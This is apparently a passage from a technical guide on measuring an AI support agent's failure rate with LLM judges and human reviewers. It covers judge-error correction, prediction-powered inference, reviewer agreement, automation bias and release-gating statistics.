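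*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to look for similar pairs among 65,704 pairs from different reviewers. The model's specificity was 96.8%, so a flag rate below 3.2% would have produced a negative estimate. The researchers set negative estimates to zero. Under the same rule, the support team's estimate would be zero at any flag rate below 10%, so a zero from this formula doesn't mean that the agent has stopped failing.

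*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction and gives an interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge. For the support team's 200 test labels, the paper's variance formula gives a standard error of about 3.3 points. Reading 200 random conversations and ignoring the judge would give a standard error of 1.8 points.

About nine-tenths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the judge's specificity, so more labelled good runs would help most. Reducing the standard error to 1.5 points would take more than 1,000 labelled good runs. To estimate how many failures the judge misses, the team would instead need more labelled failed runs.

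Lee and colleagues also worked out when the correction beats human labels alone, assuming both methods use the same number of labels and there are a very large number of judge scores. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the failure rate is 7%, both must be about 94.5% or higher. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot replies, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

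### When old labels can be reused

The correction can work with old labels, even from a set in which failures were more common than in live traffic. The support team's test set contained 20% failures. If the team applied the failure rates among that set's flagged and passed runs to live traffic, it would estimate a failure rate of 14.4%, about twice the true rate. The correction gives 7% because it uses only the share of failures that the judge flags and the share of good runs that it flags, and those rates can stay the same when failures become rarer.

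The judge's error rates can also change. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that an unchanged judge makes different errors on different versions of an agent. Suppose a new version of the support agent still fails 7% of the time but writes longer replies, and the judge's specificity falls from 90% to 88%. The flag rate rises to 16.8%, and a team that still uses the old specificity will estimate a failure rate of 9.7%, which is 2.7 points too high.

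*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the damage grows as J, defined as sensitivity + specificity − 1, gets smaller, because the correction divides by J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In one simulation, the two models' J values differed by 0.3, and correcting both with the same error rates made the comparison worse than using the raw judge scores.

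The same thing happened with real data. On biology questions, two judges had J values of 0.09 and 0.18 when grading Gemma 3, and 0.38 and 0.53 when grading Qwen 2.5. Using one set of error rates for both models on these questions produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model. Fiedler advises teams to report J, with an interval, for each model they compare. This requires labels from each model, so reusing old labels saves much less than expected.

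*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for agents. It recommends correcting judge scores only if the labelled runs cover the work being evaluated and the judge can tell good runs from bad ones. Otherwise, it recommends reporting a range of possible values. It also recommends a random audit in which each run has a known chance of selection. The paper has not tested the full procedure on real agents with live judges, but the advice is sound, since a random audit of current traffic doesn't depend on the judge's old error rates.

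### Kim's two-stage design

A team can plan for fresh labels from the start. In the design proposed by Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, the judge scores all *N* cases, and people then label a random share of them, called π. The estimate starts from the judge's scores and uses the human labels to correct them:

estimate = (1/*N*) × Σ [*m* + (δ/π) × (*Y* − *m*)]

The sum runs over all *N* cases. For each case, *m* is the human verdict predicted from the judge's output, and *Y* is the verdict the reviewer gives. In the support example, a verdict of 1 means failed and 0 means good. δ is 1 if a person reviewed the case and 0 if not. Dividing by π makes the reviewed cases represent the unreviewed ones as well.

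Suppose the team uses the judge's flag as the prediction and the reviewers read a random 3% of the conversations. In these 300 conversations, they find about 28 false flags and four missed failures, so the human-minus-judge differences add up to −24. Dividing by 0.03 scales this to −800 for the full set. The judge flagged 1,490 conversations, and adding −800 gives an estimate of 690 failures, or 6.9%.

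Kim calls the estimator doubly robust, a term from the statistics of missing data. It is valid if either the prediction or the chance of review is right, and the team always knows the chance of review because it set it. A bad judge therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

### How many human reviews the design needs

Kim's variance formula shows how much precision a given number of labels buys when every case has the same chance of review:

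σ²/*n*\* ≈ (1/*N*) × [σ² + ((1 − π)/π) × σ² × (1 − ρ²)]

Here σ² is the variance of the human verdicts, and *n*\* is the number of random human reviews that would give the same precision without a judge. ρ² is the squared correlation between the human verdicts and the predictions, and R² is its estimate from data. The first term in the brackets would remain even if people labelled all *N* cases. The second arises because people label only some of them, and it shrinks as the predictions improve.

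In Kim's example, an investigator needs the precision of 200 human reviews and has a judge with an R² of 0.70. If the judge scores 2,000 cases, 65 human reviews are enough. However many more cases the judge scores, the number of human reviews can't fall below *n*\*(1 − ρ²), which is 200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60 here. Extra judge scores eventually add almost no precision because the uncertainty comes from the small number of human reviews.

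The support team's judge would save far fewer reviews. Its R² on live traffic is about 0.25, so the team would still need at least 75% of the original number. To match 300 random reviews, it would need about 226. The judge's high agreement on good conversations does little to raise R², just as it does little to raise kappa.

False flags are the main reason for the low R². If the judge's specificity rose from 90% to 98%, R² would rise to 0.57. Raising sensitivity from 80% to 92.5% would bring it only to 0.33. A team that wants to measure the failure rate should therefore reduce false flags first, even though missed failures may do customers more harm.

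The team needs an estimate of R² to plan the number of reviews, but the estimate from the judge's test set is too high. That set has 20% failures, and its R² is 0.43. A team that used this value would plan 173 reviews, expecting the precision of 300, but would get the precision of about 230. Kim suggests using a deliberately low R² or trying several plausible values.

The formula also assumes that reviewers are right, which Kim acknowledges is doubtful in many clinical settings. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which studies partial human audits of multiple-choice tests, doesn't fully model errors in human labels either. If reviewers often make the same mistake, a larger sample will make the estimate more precise but won't remove the bias.

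### Reviewing more where the judge predicts poorly

Kim also lets the chance of review differ between groups. In one example, a judge scores 500 cases of each of two kinds, with an R² of 0.8 for the first and 0.3 for the second. To match the precision of 200 human reviews, people must label at least 94 cases, 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second. Labeling 150 and 45 gives the same precision but takes more than twice as many reviews.

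The gain is usually smaller when the baseline gives every case the same chance of review. Kim found a saving of up to 12.9% when R² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, but barely 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3.

Splitting the support team's conversations into flagged and passed helps much more, making 300 reviews as precise as 600 random ones. Kim's calculation assumes that human verdicts vary equally in both groups and only the judge's usefulness differs. But in the support example, verdicts vary about 14 times as much among flagged conversations as among passed ones. When failures are rare, a team gains more by using the judge to choose which cases people read than by using it only to adjust the results of a uniform sample.

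Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) also found that dividing cases into suitable groups can substantially narrow intervals (*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*).

### Prediction-powered inference

The method Fisch and colleagues extended, prediction-powered inference, is closely related to Kim's design. It combines a small labelled sample with predictions on a much larger unlabelled one. For a failure rate, it can be written as

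estimate = failure rate in the reviewed sample + λ × (flag rate in all traffic − flag rate in the reviewed sample)

Suppose the reviewers read 300 random conversations and find 24 failures (8%). The judge flagged 54 of the same 300 (18%), more than its usual 14.9%, so the sample probably contains more failures than normal. With λ at 0.36, the method lowers the estimate by about 1.1 points, to 6.9%.

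The original method sets λ to 1, while a later version, PPI++, chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. The choice of λ matters a lot when the judge produces many false flags. In the support example, the standard error is 1.5 points if we ignore the judge, rises to 1.9 with the original method, and falls to 1.3 with the best λ. That λ is about 0.36, the difference between the failure rates of flagged and passed conversations.

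*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with pass or fail verdicts and enough data, no comparable method is more precise than PPI++ on a uniform random sample. The paper also proposes an estimator that is equally precise in large samples. For pass or fail verdicts, this estimator averages the failure rates among flagged and passed cases, weighted by each group's share. The support team can therefore use the simple calculation at the start without losing precision.

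Chen and colleagues compared the methods on three sets of Chatbot Arena votes, with 10% of the votes as labels. PPI++ gave 90% intervals that were 27 to 30 points wide, while those from the Rogan-Gladen correction were 76 to 96 points wide. The raw judge scores were worse than either. In several cases, their 90% intervals missed the true value in all 1,000 random splits. The judges were weak, with J values between 0.14 and 0.46, so the Rogan-Gladen correction would do better with a good judge.

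Lee and colleagues prefer the correction because prediction-powered inference becomes biased when failures are more common in the labelled sample than in the traffic. With the support team's old test set, the original method would give an estimated failure rate of 10.9%. Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled cases are a random sample of the same traffic. Each paper's conclusion is correct under its own assumptions. A team with fresh random labels should use PPI++ or weighted groups, while a team with only old labels has to use the correction and assume that the judge's error rates haven't changed.

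*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* tested the newer method, PPI++, in simulations with versions of coding agents. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 89.5% of the time with 20 audited tasks and 94.4% with 160, so very small audits make the result look more certain than it is. The intervals were only modestly narrower than those from human audits alone, and the original method's were wider.

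Most of these methods also assume that earlier results don't affect which cases people label next, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). A team that reads more subscription conversations after each bad week should record each conversation's new chance of being selected and use a method designed for selection rates that change with earlier results.

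### The limit on what a judge can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if cases are chosen uniformly at random, no unbiased method of combining judge scores with human labels can be more precise than using 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many human labels alone. This is Kim's floor in another form. For the support team, 1/(1 − ρ²) is about 1.34, so 300 reviews combined with judge scores can give an estimate at most as precise as one from about 400 reviews alone.

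They also showed that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, so the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels. The support agent meets this condition because it succeeds in 93% of conversations and the judge agrees with reviewers on 89%. The condition is most likely to hold for the best agents, because the more often an agent succeeds, the more accurate its judge has to be to avoid this limit.

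In the researchers' tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot replies, the gain from pass or fail judge scores was less than a factor of two, and often much less, except when a strong model judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probability instead of its verdict increased the gain somewhat. The models tested are old, but the mathematical limit also applies to newer ones.

High agreement between a judge and human reviewers doesn't guarantee that the team will need fewer reviews. Suppose a judge flagged 7% of the support conversations at random. It would agree with the reviewers 87% of the time and report the correct failure rate, but it would save no reviews. The team could only know that the rate was correct by estimating it from human labels.

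The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply to the 120/180 split, because that sample isn't uniform. It also doesn't apply if judging is much easier than the task, since the judge can then be right more often than the agent. For example, checking whether a promised refund exists is far easier than handling the whole conversation. If the judge's specificity rose to 98%, it would agree with reviewers on about 97% of conversations, and each label could be worth up to 2.3.

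### Whether a tested judge can replace reviewers

Researchers disagree about whether human labels have to stay in the estimate. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a test for when it is justified to use a model's labels instead of human ones. The test compares the model with each human annotator in turn, making some allowance for the model being cheaper. The model passes if, with that allowance, it does significantly better than at least half the annotators.

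*AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether people and a model agree with one another about as well as people alone do. It works even if different people labelled different cases, and about 100 labelled cases are often enough. According to the paper, the test can't detect errors the model shares with the annotators, and a pass means little when the annotators rarely agree.

Kim argues for keeping the human labels in the estimate. Teams usually measure the judge's agreement with the labels once, then discard them and rely on the judge alone, but good average agreement can hide weak areas. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models (weighted kappa) ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects. She accepts relying on the judge alone where the criterion is well defined and mistakes have limited consequences.

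The replacement tests are useful for deciding whether a model's labels are about as good as another annotator's, but a published failure rate requires a higher standard. Suppose that in every 100 good conversations, the judge wrongly fails two more than a reviewer would. That adds nearly two points to a failure rate of 7%, and a test on 100 cases is unlikely to detect it. Having the judge score more conversations won't reduce the error, because it is in the same direction every time.

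For the support agent, it seems better to keep human labels in any failure rate that the company publishes or uses for an important decision. The team already pays for 300 reviews a week, so including them costs almost nothing. The team could let a tested judge score tone on its own, because a small error in those scores matters little. A judge's pass in a replacement test should no longer count once the agent changes.

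### When reviewers find no severe failures

Suppose the reviewers read 300 conversations drawn at random from all traffic and find no refunds to the wrong person. If 1% of conversations had this failure, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%, which could still mean about 100 such refunds a week if the agent handles 10,000 conversations a week.

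By the rule of three, if a random sample of *n* cases contains no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one conversation in 10,000 has a severe failure, the reviewers would have to read 30,000 without finding any. That would take them 100 weeks, and the agent would probably change several times before they finished.

The rule applies only to random samples, so the 240/60 split gives a weaker guarantee than 300 random reviews would. If the 60 passed conversations contain no severe failures, the limit is 3/60, or 5% of the passed group, which is about 425 unflagged severe failures a week. After a year of audits that find no severe failures in 3,120 passed conversations, the limit would still be about eight a week.

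Reviewing a sample by hand can't show that a failure this rare is under control, so the team has to rely on code checks such as the comparison of payer and recipient. The team can test that check on planted failures, which takes far fewer cases because each one should trigger it.

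## Getting reliable verdicts from reviewers

The calculations so far mostly treat reviewers' labels as correct, but reviewers make mistakes. If they miss 10% of the failures they read and wrongly fail 2% of the good conversations, a true failure rate of 7% will look like 8.2% (0.07 × 0.90 + 0.93 × 0.02). The team therefore has to measure its reviewers' error rates, as it does the judge's.

### One expert or several

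*AI Evals* advises most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one domain expert whose verdict on quality is final, which avoids endless arguments about the standard. For a tool that analyses legal documents, the expert could be a lawyer. Companies that work across several fields or cultures may need more reviewers.

The guide cautions against outsourcing labelling because outside labellers don't know the product and the team misses what it would have learned by doing the reading itself. It makes exceptions for mechanical checks, such as whether a phone number is valid, and for experts the company brings in-house. For example, AnkiHub, which makes study material for medical students, hired fourth-year medical students to evaluate its content.

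A single reviewer can make the same mistake repeatedly without anyone noticing. If the expert wrongly believes that customers have 30 days to return a kettle, every label that depends on that deadline will be wrong in the same way. A good arrangement for the support team is to have a few experienced staff do most of the reading, while one named expert settles disputes and is responsible for the standard.

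### Reading some cases twice

Two people should also separately label a share of each week's conversations, as they did for the judge's test. In *CodeTracer* (2026), a study of coding agents, annotators did this for a random 15% of traces. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, did it for 30% of the traces from three of its agents. At 15%, the support team's 300 readings would cover 261 conversations, 39 of them twice. One week's 39 pairs of labels are too few for a useful kappa, but eight weeks would give about 310.

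People agree much more on whether a run failed than on where it went wrong. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, kappa between two people was 0.77 to 0.88 on whether the agent had completed the task. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), annotators looked for the step that caused each failure in long traces. Pairs of annotators chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of pairs the two choices were more than 20 steps apart.

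*CodeTracer* reports that its annotators agreed on the step where the error arose with a kappa of 0.73. They had a reference solution and could run the software. They started from the failed test and worked backwards, asking at each point which earlier decision had led to the problem. This method may not explain the difference in agreement, because the two studies used different traces, but the support team can easily copy it by starting from the missing refund. A second person should also locate the error before engineers plan an expensive repair around one step.

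When two reviewers disagree, *AI Evals* suggests asking which part of the rubric caused the disagreement and what rule would settle the next such case. If they still disagree, the expert decides and records the reason. A third reviewer can also improve accuracy with little extra reviewing. If each reviewer is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, two reviewers will disagree on 18% of cases. Sending only those cases to a third reviewer makes the final verdict right 97% of the time, with an average of 2.18 reviews per case instead of three. The real gain will be smaller because some conversations are hard for everyone.

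The team should calculate kappa from the verdicts reviewers gave before any discussion, and keep the disputed cases. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) started with 110 software traces, kept the 86 on which at least two of three annotators chose the same critical step, and reported agreement on those. Dropping disputed cases makes sense for a benchmark, which needs clear answers, but a failure rate that left out a fifth of the conversations this way would describe only the easy ones.

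### Known cases in the queue

Double reading can't reveal a mistake that both readers make. To find such mistakes, the team can add conversations whose correct verdict it already knows to the reviewers' queue. Ten planted failures a week would take 50 minutes to read. After ten weeks, the team could estimate the reviewers' sensitivity to within about six percentage points, if it is near 90%. The team must exclude the planted cases from the reported failure rate.

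Easy check questions mainly catch reviewers who aren't paying attention. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, gave each annotator two check questions on which nearly all earlier annotators had agreed. The failure rate was 11.6%, and it did not change significantly when annotators saw a model's suggestions, even though those suggestions strongly affected their other answers.

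In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that they had to apply the definitions to recognise. The support team should therefore plant some polite, well-written conversations in which the agent misapplies the refund policy.

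### What a reviewer has to see

Besides the database record, the viewer should show any confirmation or email the agent produced, as *AI Evals* recommends. An expert on refunds can then answer "Did the customer get the money?" without interpreting tool calls. Long tool outputs can stay collapsed until the reviewer wants them.

Ordinary software is often a poor fit for this. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Annotrace*, point out that tools for recording traces lack structured labelling, while tools for labelling text don't recognise steps or tool calls. Their tool turns each run into an ordered, nested list of steps. It also has a model answer the labelling questions first, so a team using it should check that reviewers can't see those answers too early.

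For very long traces, *AI Evals* suggests software that extracts the relevant passages and links to their original location. Annotators for *LongRCA Bench* navigated traces using a model's factual summaries, which gave no opinion on the cause, and had to support every label with evidence from the original trace. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* asked reviewers to cite the steps behind a verdict, which also makes disputes quicker to settle.

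### How many hours the reading takes

At five minutes each, 300 reviews take 25 hours a week. Longer traces quickly make that impossible:

| Minutes per trace | Hours for 300 traces | Traces read in 25 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 300 |
| 20 | 100 | 75 |
| 40 | 200 | 37 |

The middle row is realistic. Annotators for *Counsel* (2026) took about 20 minutes per trace on simulated customer service and 30 on data-analysis code, though they were checking each error a judge had marked, which takes longer than giving a single pass or fail.

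At forty minutes per trace, 300 reviews would occupy five full-time people. If the team kept to 25 hours, it could read only 37 random traces, and the standard error of its failure rate would be 4.2 points instead of 1.5. If one trace in ten takes forty minutes and the rest take five, 300 reviews need 42.5 hours. The team can select long traces less often if it gives each one proportionally more weight when calculating the failure rate.

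An overloaded review queue can still look as if it is working. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant had not responded. Court staff have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements, which took the study's research assistants 14 minutes. The court rejected none of the 92 requests in a random sample, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

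In one experiment, law students with up to ten minutes per case rejected 73% of such defective cases, but also 18% of cases without those defects. They had both more time and an explicit checklist, so we can't tell which helped more. The support team should first decide how much time each trace needs, then work out how many it can read.

### A judge that outscored annotators

*Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared a GPT-4o judge with human annotators at Airbnb. In 522 cases, both judged whether a model's notes on a support conversation covered the customer's issue, recorded what the support worker had promised, and were true to the conversation. The annotators' verdict was the majority over three passes, and an expert auditor's labels served as the answer key.

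| Question | Judge's accuracy | Annotators' accuracy | Judge's sensitivity | Annotators' sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's issue | 97.4% | 95.9% | 59.3% | 63.0% |
| Promises | 96.5% | 96.5% | 58.3% | 33.3% |
| Truthfulness | 93.5% | 92.9% | 72.7% | 45.6% |

The sensitivity columns are based on the assumption that the paper counts flawed notes as positives. Wu and colleagues conclude that the judge did better on almost every measure, and it was about 15 times faster.

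The judge's lead over the annotators is small, however. The published rates imply that it made about ten fewer mistakes in total, and that the three questions had only about 27, 12 and 22 flawed cases. On promises, the judge found seven of the 12 flaws and the annotators found four. If those counts are right, a grader that passed every case would have been more accurate than either the judge or the annotators on promises and truthfulness.

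The instructions also differed. The judge's prompt listed things that don't count as a promise, such as an action the worker completed during the conversation, but the annotators' printed guidelines did not.

The study is good evidence that a majority of annotators can be wrong, and that a team should have an expert check their work. It doesn't show that a judge is better than an expert, because an expert supplied the answers. Notes on a conversation are also much easier to check than an agent's trace with a database behind it. A team that repeats the comparison should hide both sets of verdicts from the auditor, who might otherwise favor one.

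### Deference to the judge

Reviewers who see a machine's verdict first tend to agree with it. In Schroeder and colleagues' preregistered experiment, 410 crowd workers tagged quotations from community conversations. A tag counted as chosen if at least three of five workers picked it. On the main set, about health and vaccines, workers who couldn't see GPT-4's suggestions chose 40% of the tags it had suggested, while workers who could see them chose between 81% and 87%. Workers who saw the suggestions were also more confident, but no faster.

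The researchers then used the workers' tags to grade GPT-4. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its own tags hadn't changed. The task was subjective and the workers weren't experts, so some of them may have changed their minds for good reasons. But a score is a poor measure of a model if the model influenced the tags used to grade it.

The same thing could have happened in the support team's test, where the judge caught 32 of 40 failures and wrongly flagged 16 of 160 good runs. If reviewers had seen the judge's verdicts and accepted half of its mistakes, its measured sensitivity would have been 91% instead of 80%, and its measured specificity 95% instead of 90%.

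Having two people review each item doesn't protect against the influence of a suggestion they both see. When GPT-4's tags were already highlighted, the share of them that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38%. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for failed coding runs, and two people then checked them independently. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.78 to 0.94, but the shared draft may account for part of it.

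Experts also defer to wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. The wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

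The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of this effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It cites a study by Beck and colleagues in which people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when they had to supply the right value. But those participants also changed fewer suggestions that were already right, and their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. A fair design would ask reviewers for a short reason whether they agree or disagree with the judge, so that neither answer takes less work.

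People who viewed AI favourably missed more errors in that experiment. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference, though it was only £0.75. The study had no group without suggestions, so it can't show how much the suggestions changed people's accuracy.

### Blind first reading

The simplest protection is to hide the judge's verdict until the reviewer has given one. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used this order for labelling text, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues more generally that people and AI should judge a case independently before anyone combines their answers. For the support team, it would work like this:

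1. The reviewer sees the trace, the database record and the rubric. Flagged and passed conversations arrive in random order, without the judge's verdict or the reason for selection.

2. The reviewer records a verdict and the steps that support it. The software saves this first verdict permanently.

3. The viewer then shows the judge's verdict, its evidence and why the team selected the case.

4. The reviewer may change the verdict but has to give a reason. Another reviewer, who has seen neither verdict, settles the changed cases.

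The team tests the judge only against reviewers' first verdicts. The second look is still useful because the judge sometimes detects something a person missed, as the model did in *WhoSaidIt*.

There is a good case for showing reviewers the judge's reasons earlier when the evidence is hard to find in a long trace. Worledge and colleagues gave some of their 66 law students an AI assistant that recommended a verdict on each requirement and quoted the passages supporting it. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the others and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. They caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but accepted some.

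The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement, so following it usually helped. The experiment also didn't separate the effect of the quotations from that of the recommendations. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that showing fact-checkers the AI's label, explanation and confidence led them to rely on it too much, while showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

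For a forty-minute trace, the viewing tool could highlight the steps the automated judge relied on but hide its verdict. The reviewer still needs the whole trace and the database record, because a judge that overlooked the missing refund won't highlight it. When a customer may be in distress, the person taking over should see the judge's reasons immediately, because helping the customer quickly matters more than getting an unbiased verdict.

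### Tired reviewers and rare failures

People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, and only about one in 60 of the conversations the judge passed is a failure. Mixing the 60 audit conversations with the 240 flagged ones raises the share of failures in the queue to about 30% and makes it harder for reviewers to guess what the judge decided.

Wrong fail verdicts are just as damaging in the audit sample. If reviewers wrongly fail 2% of good conversations, they will add about one false failure a week to the one real failure expected in the sample, roughly doubling the estimate of how many failures the judge misses. A second person should read every failure found in the audit. This takes only a few minutes, and the random double readings check the passes.

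Several people should share the 25 hours. Showing conversations in random order keeps the long or difficult ones from piling up at the end of a shift. Planting failures early and late in a session will show whether reviewers miss more when they are tired. Speed is a less reliable sign. Beck and colleagues' participants spent less time on later items, but time spent did not consistently predict accuracy.

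### Approving an action before it happens

A review after the run comes too late to help the customer in that conversation, but an approver can stop a proposed action before it happens. Approval is worth the delay when the action is costly and hard to reverse, such as a large refund to a new bank account. For small refunds that the company can correct later, reviewing a sample is enough. Approving all 10,000 conversations would take 167 hours a week, even at one minute each.

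Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

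Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so it probably doesn't apply to an ordinary refund agent. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). They apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, but reviewing a weekly sample of finished runs would not let anyone stop or override a system in use.

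Approvers are especially likely to defer to the agent because they start from its proposal. For the largest refunds, the approver could see only the customer's claim, the order and the policy, and decide on an amount before seeing the agent's figure. The team should also review a random sample of approved actions, because if an approver never refuses, the agent may be excellent or the approver may have stopped checking.

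An approval should cover one exact amount and recipient, and it should lapse if the agent changes either. The software must also have a rule for when an approver runs out of time. In Worledge and colleagues' experiment, the website marked unanswered requirements as satisfied after ten minutes. A refund queue should instead hold the payment until somebody decides.

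## Deciding whether a version may be released

Whenever engineers change the agent's instructions, tools or model, they create a new version, and somebody has to decide whether it may replace the one customers are using. Software can score every test run, but people should read the runs that changed before anyone relies on the scores. For the support team, the procedure has seven steps:

1. Run the old and new versions on the regression suite and on a set of harder tasks, several times each.

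2. Apply the same code checks and the same judge to every run.

3. Stop if the new version breaks a rule that blocks a release.

4. Compare the two versions task by task.

5. Have people read the tasks whose results changed and correct any wrong verdicts.

6. Decide, and record the reason.

7. Send a small share of traffic to the new version before it replaces the old one.

The old version has to run again because its stored scores may come from a different judge model. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* warns that a newer judge can make an unchanged agent seem better or worse. Arize sells evaluation software, and its article builds on a talk by Marius Buleandra, who works on agents at Anthropic.

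### Regression tasks and capability tasks

Anthropic expects a pass rate of nearly 100% on the regression suite, so a drop suggests that something broke. Capability tasks are harder tasks that the agent often fails, and they show whether a change made the agent better.

Capability tasks stop being informative once the agent passes nearly all of them. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code-review company that was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests gave the model one attempt at each coding problem and missed the gains on longer, more complex work. If a strong model fails a task every time over many runs, Anthropic advises checking the task and its graders first, because the task is more likely to be broken than too hard.

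Even a good agent will fail some regression tasks by chance. If it succeeds at each of 200 tasks 98% of the time, it will fail about four in a typical round and pass all 200 in only about 2% of rounds. A team that blocked a release whenever any task failed would almost never release anything.

### Passing once and passing every time

Two measures summarise repeated runs of a task. If *p* is the chance that one run succeeds, and the runs are independent, then

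pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^*k* = *p*^*k*

Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them do. If each run has a 75% chance of success, pass@3 is 98% and pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%. Pass@10 is almost 100% and pass^10 is about 6%.

Anthropic recommends pass@*k* for tools where one working solution is enough, such as a program that proposes several repairs and tests each one. For agents that deal with customers, who expect good behaviour every time, it recommends pass^*k*. The support team should also report the single-run success rate, because each customer has only one conversation and this rate shows how many get good service.

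The team should calculate pass^*k* for each task before averaging. Suppose the agent always succeeds at half the tasks and succeeds at the other half 50% of the time. Its average success rate is 75%. Cubing that average gives 42%, but calculating pass^3 for each task and then averaging gives the correct figure of 56%.

Rerunning only the failed runs inflates the score. An agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time will pass it 94% of the time if every failure gets a second attempt, because the team is then measuring pass@2. Rerunning can be legitimate, for example when a tool was down. Arize recommends recording timeouts and expired credentials separately from the agent's mistakes. The team can then repeat every run that an outage affected, whether the agent passed or failed.

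### Failures that block a release

A failure should block a release automatically if a fixed rule can establish it and no improvement elsewhere would make the company accept it. Everything else needs a person's decision:

| Test result | Decision |
|---|---|
| A refund without a successful identity check, above the limit or to the wrong person, in any run | Block automatically |
| A regression task that passed every run now fails every run | Block until somebody explains it |
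| A regression task passes less often than before | A person reads the runs |
| The judge flags a policy quotation | A person reads the run |
| Replies are slower, costlier or less friendly | A person weighs this against the gains |
| The reference solution fails its own check | Repair the test and run both versions again |

The judge's flags shouldn't block a release by themselves. With a specificity of 90%, the support team's judge would wrongly flag about 20 of 200 runs from an agent that made no mistakes.

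An automatic block can also be wrong, because the code check behind it may be faulty. In that case, the engineers should repair the check and rerun both versions. If a manager overrules the block instead, the faulty check stays in place and people get used to ignoring it.

Passing these checks doesn't prove the agent is safe. If 50 tasks test the identity rule and the new version completes three runs of each without a violation, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is about 2%. The true limit is probably higher because three runs of one task provide less information than single runs of three different tasks. The refund tool therefore needs its own check before it sends money.

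### Comparing two versions on 200 tasks

Suppose each version attempts 200 tasks once. The old version passes 184 (92%) and the new one passes 190 (95%):

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 180 | 4 | 184 |
| Old version fails | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Total | 190 | 10 | 200 |

Ten tasks improved and four got worse, so the gain is (10 − 4) / 200, or 3 percentage points. With *b* tasks improved and *c* worse out of *n*, its standard error is

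√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

The standard error here is √(14 − 0.18) / 200, or 1.9 points, and the 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 6.6 points. If the team ignored that both versions attempted the same tasks, it would calculate a standard error of 2.5 points. With separate sets of tasks, it would need about 350 tasks for each version to reach 1.9.

An exact test uses only the 14 tasks whose results changed. If each was equally likely to improve or get worse, they would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 4 about 18% of the time (two-sided *p* = 0.18), so the gain could easily be luck. The team would need about 600 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3 points at the usual 5% significance level, assuming the same share of tasks changed result.

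The team may still have good reason to release the new version. If it costs half as much to run, the company may only need to know that it isn't much worse. A team that had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to one point could release a version whose interval starts at −0.6. Choosing the limit after seeing the result would make it too easy to approve any version.

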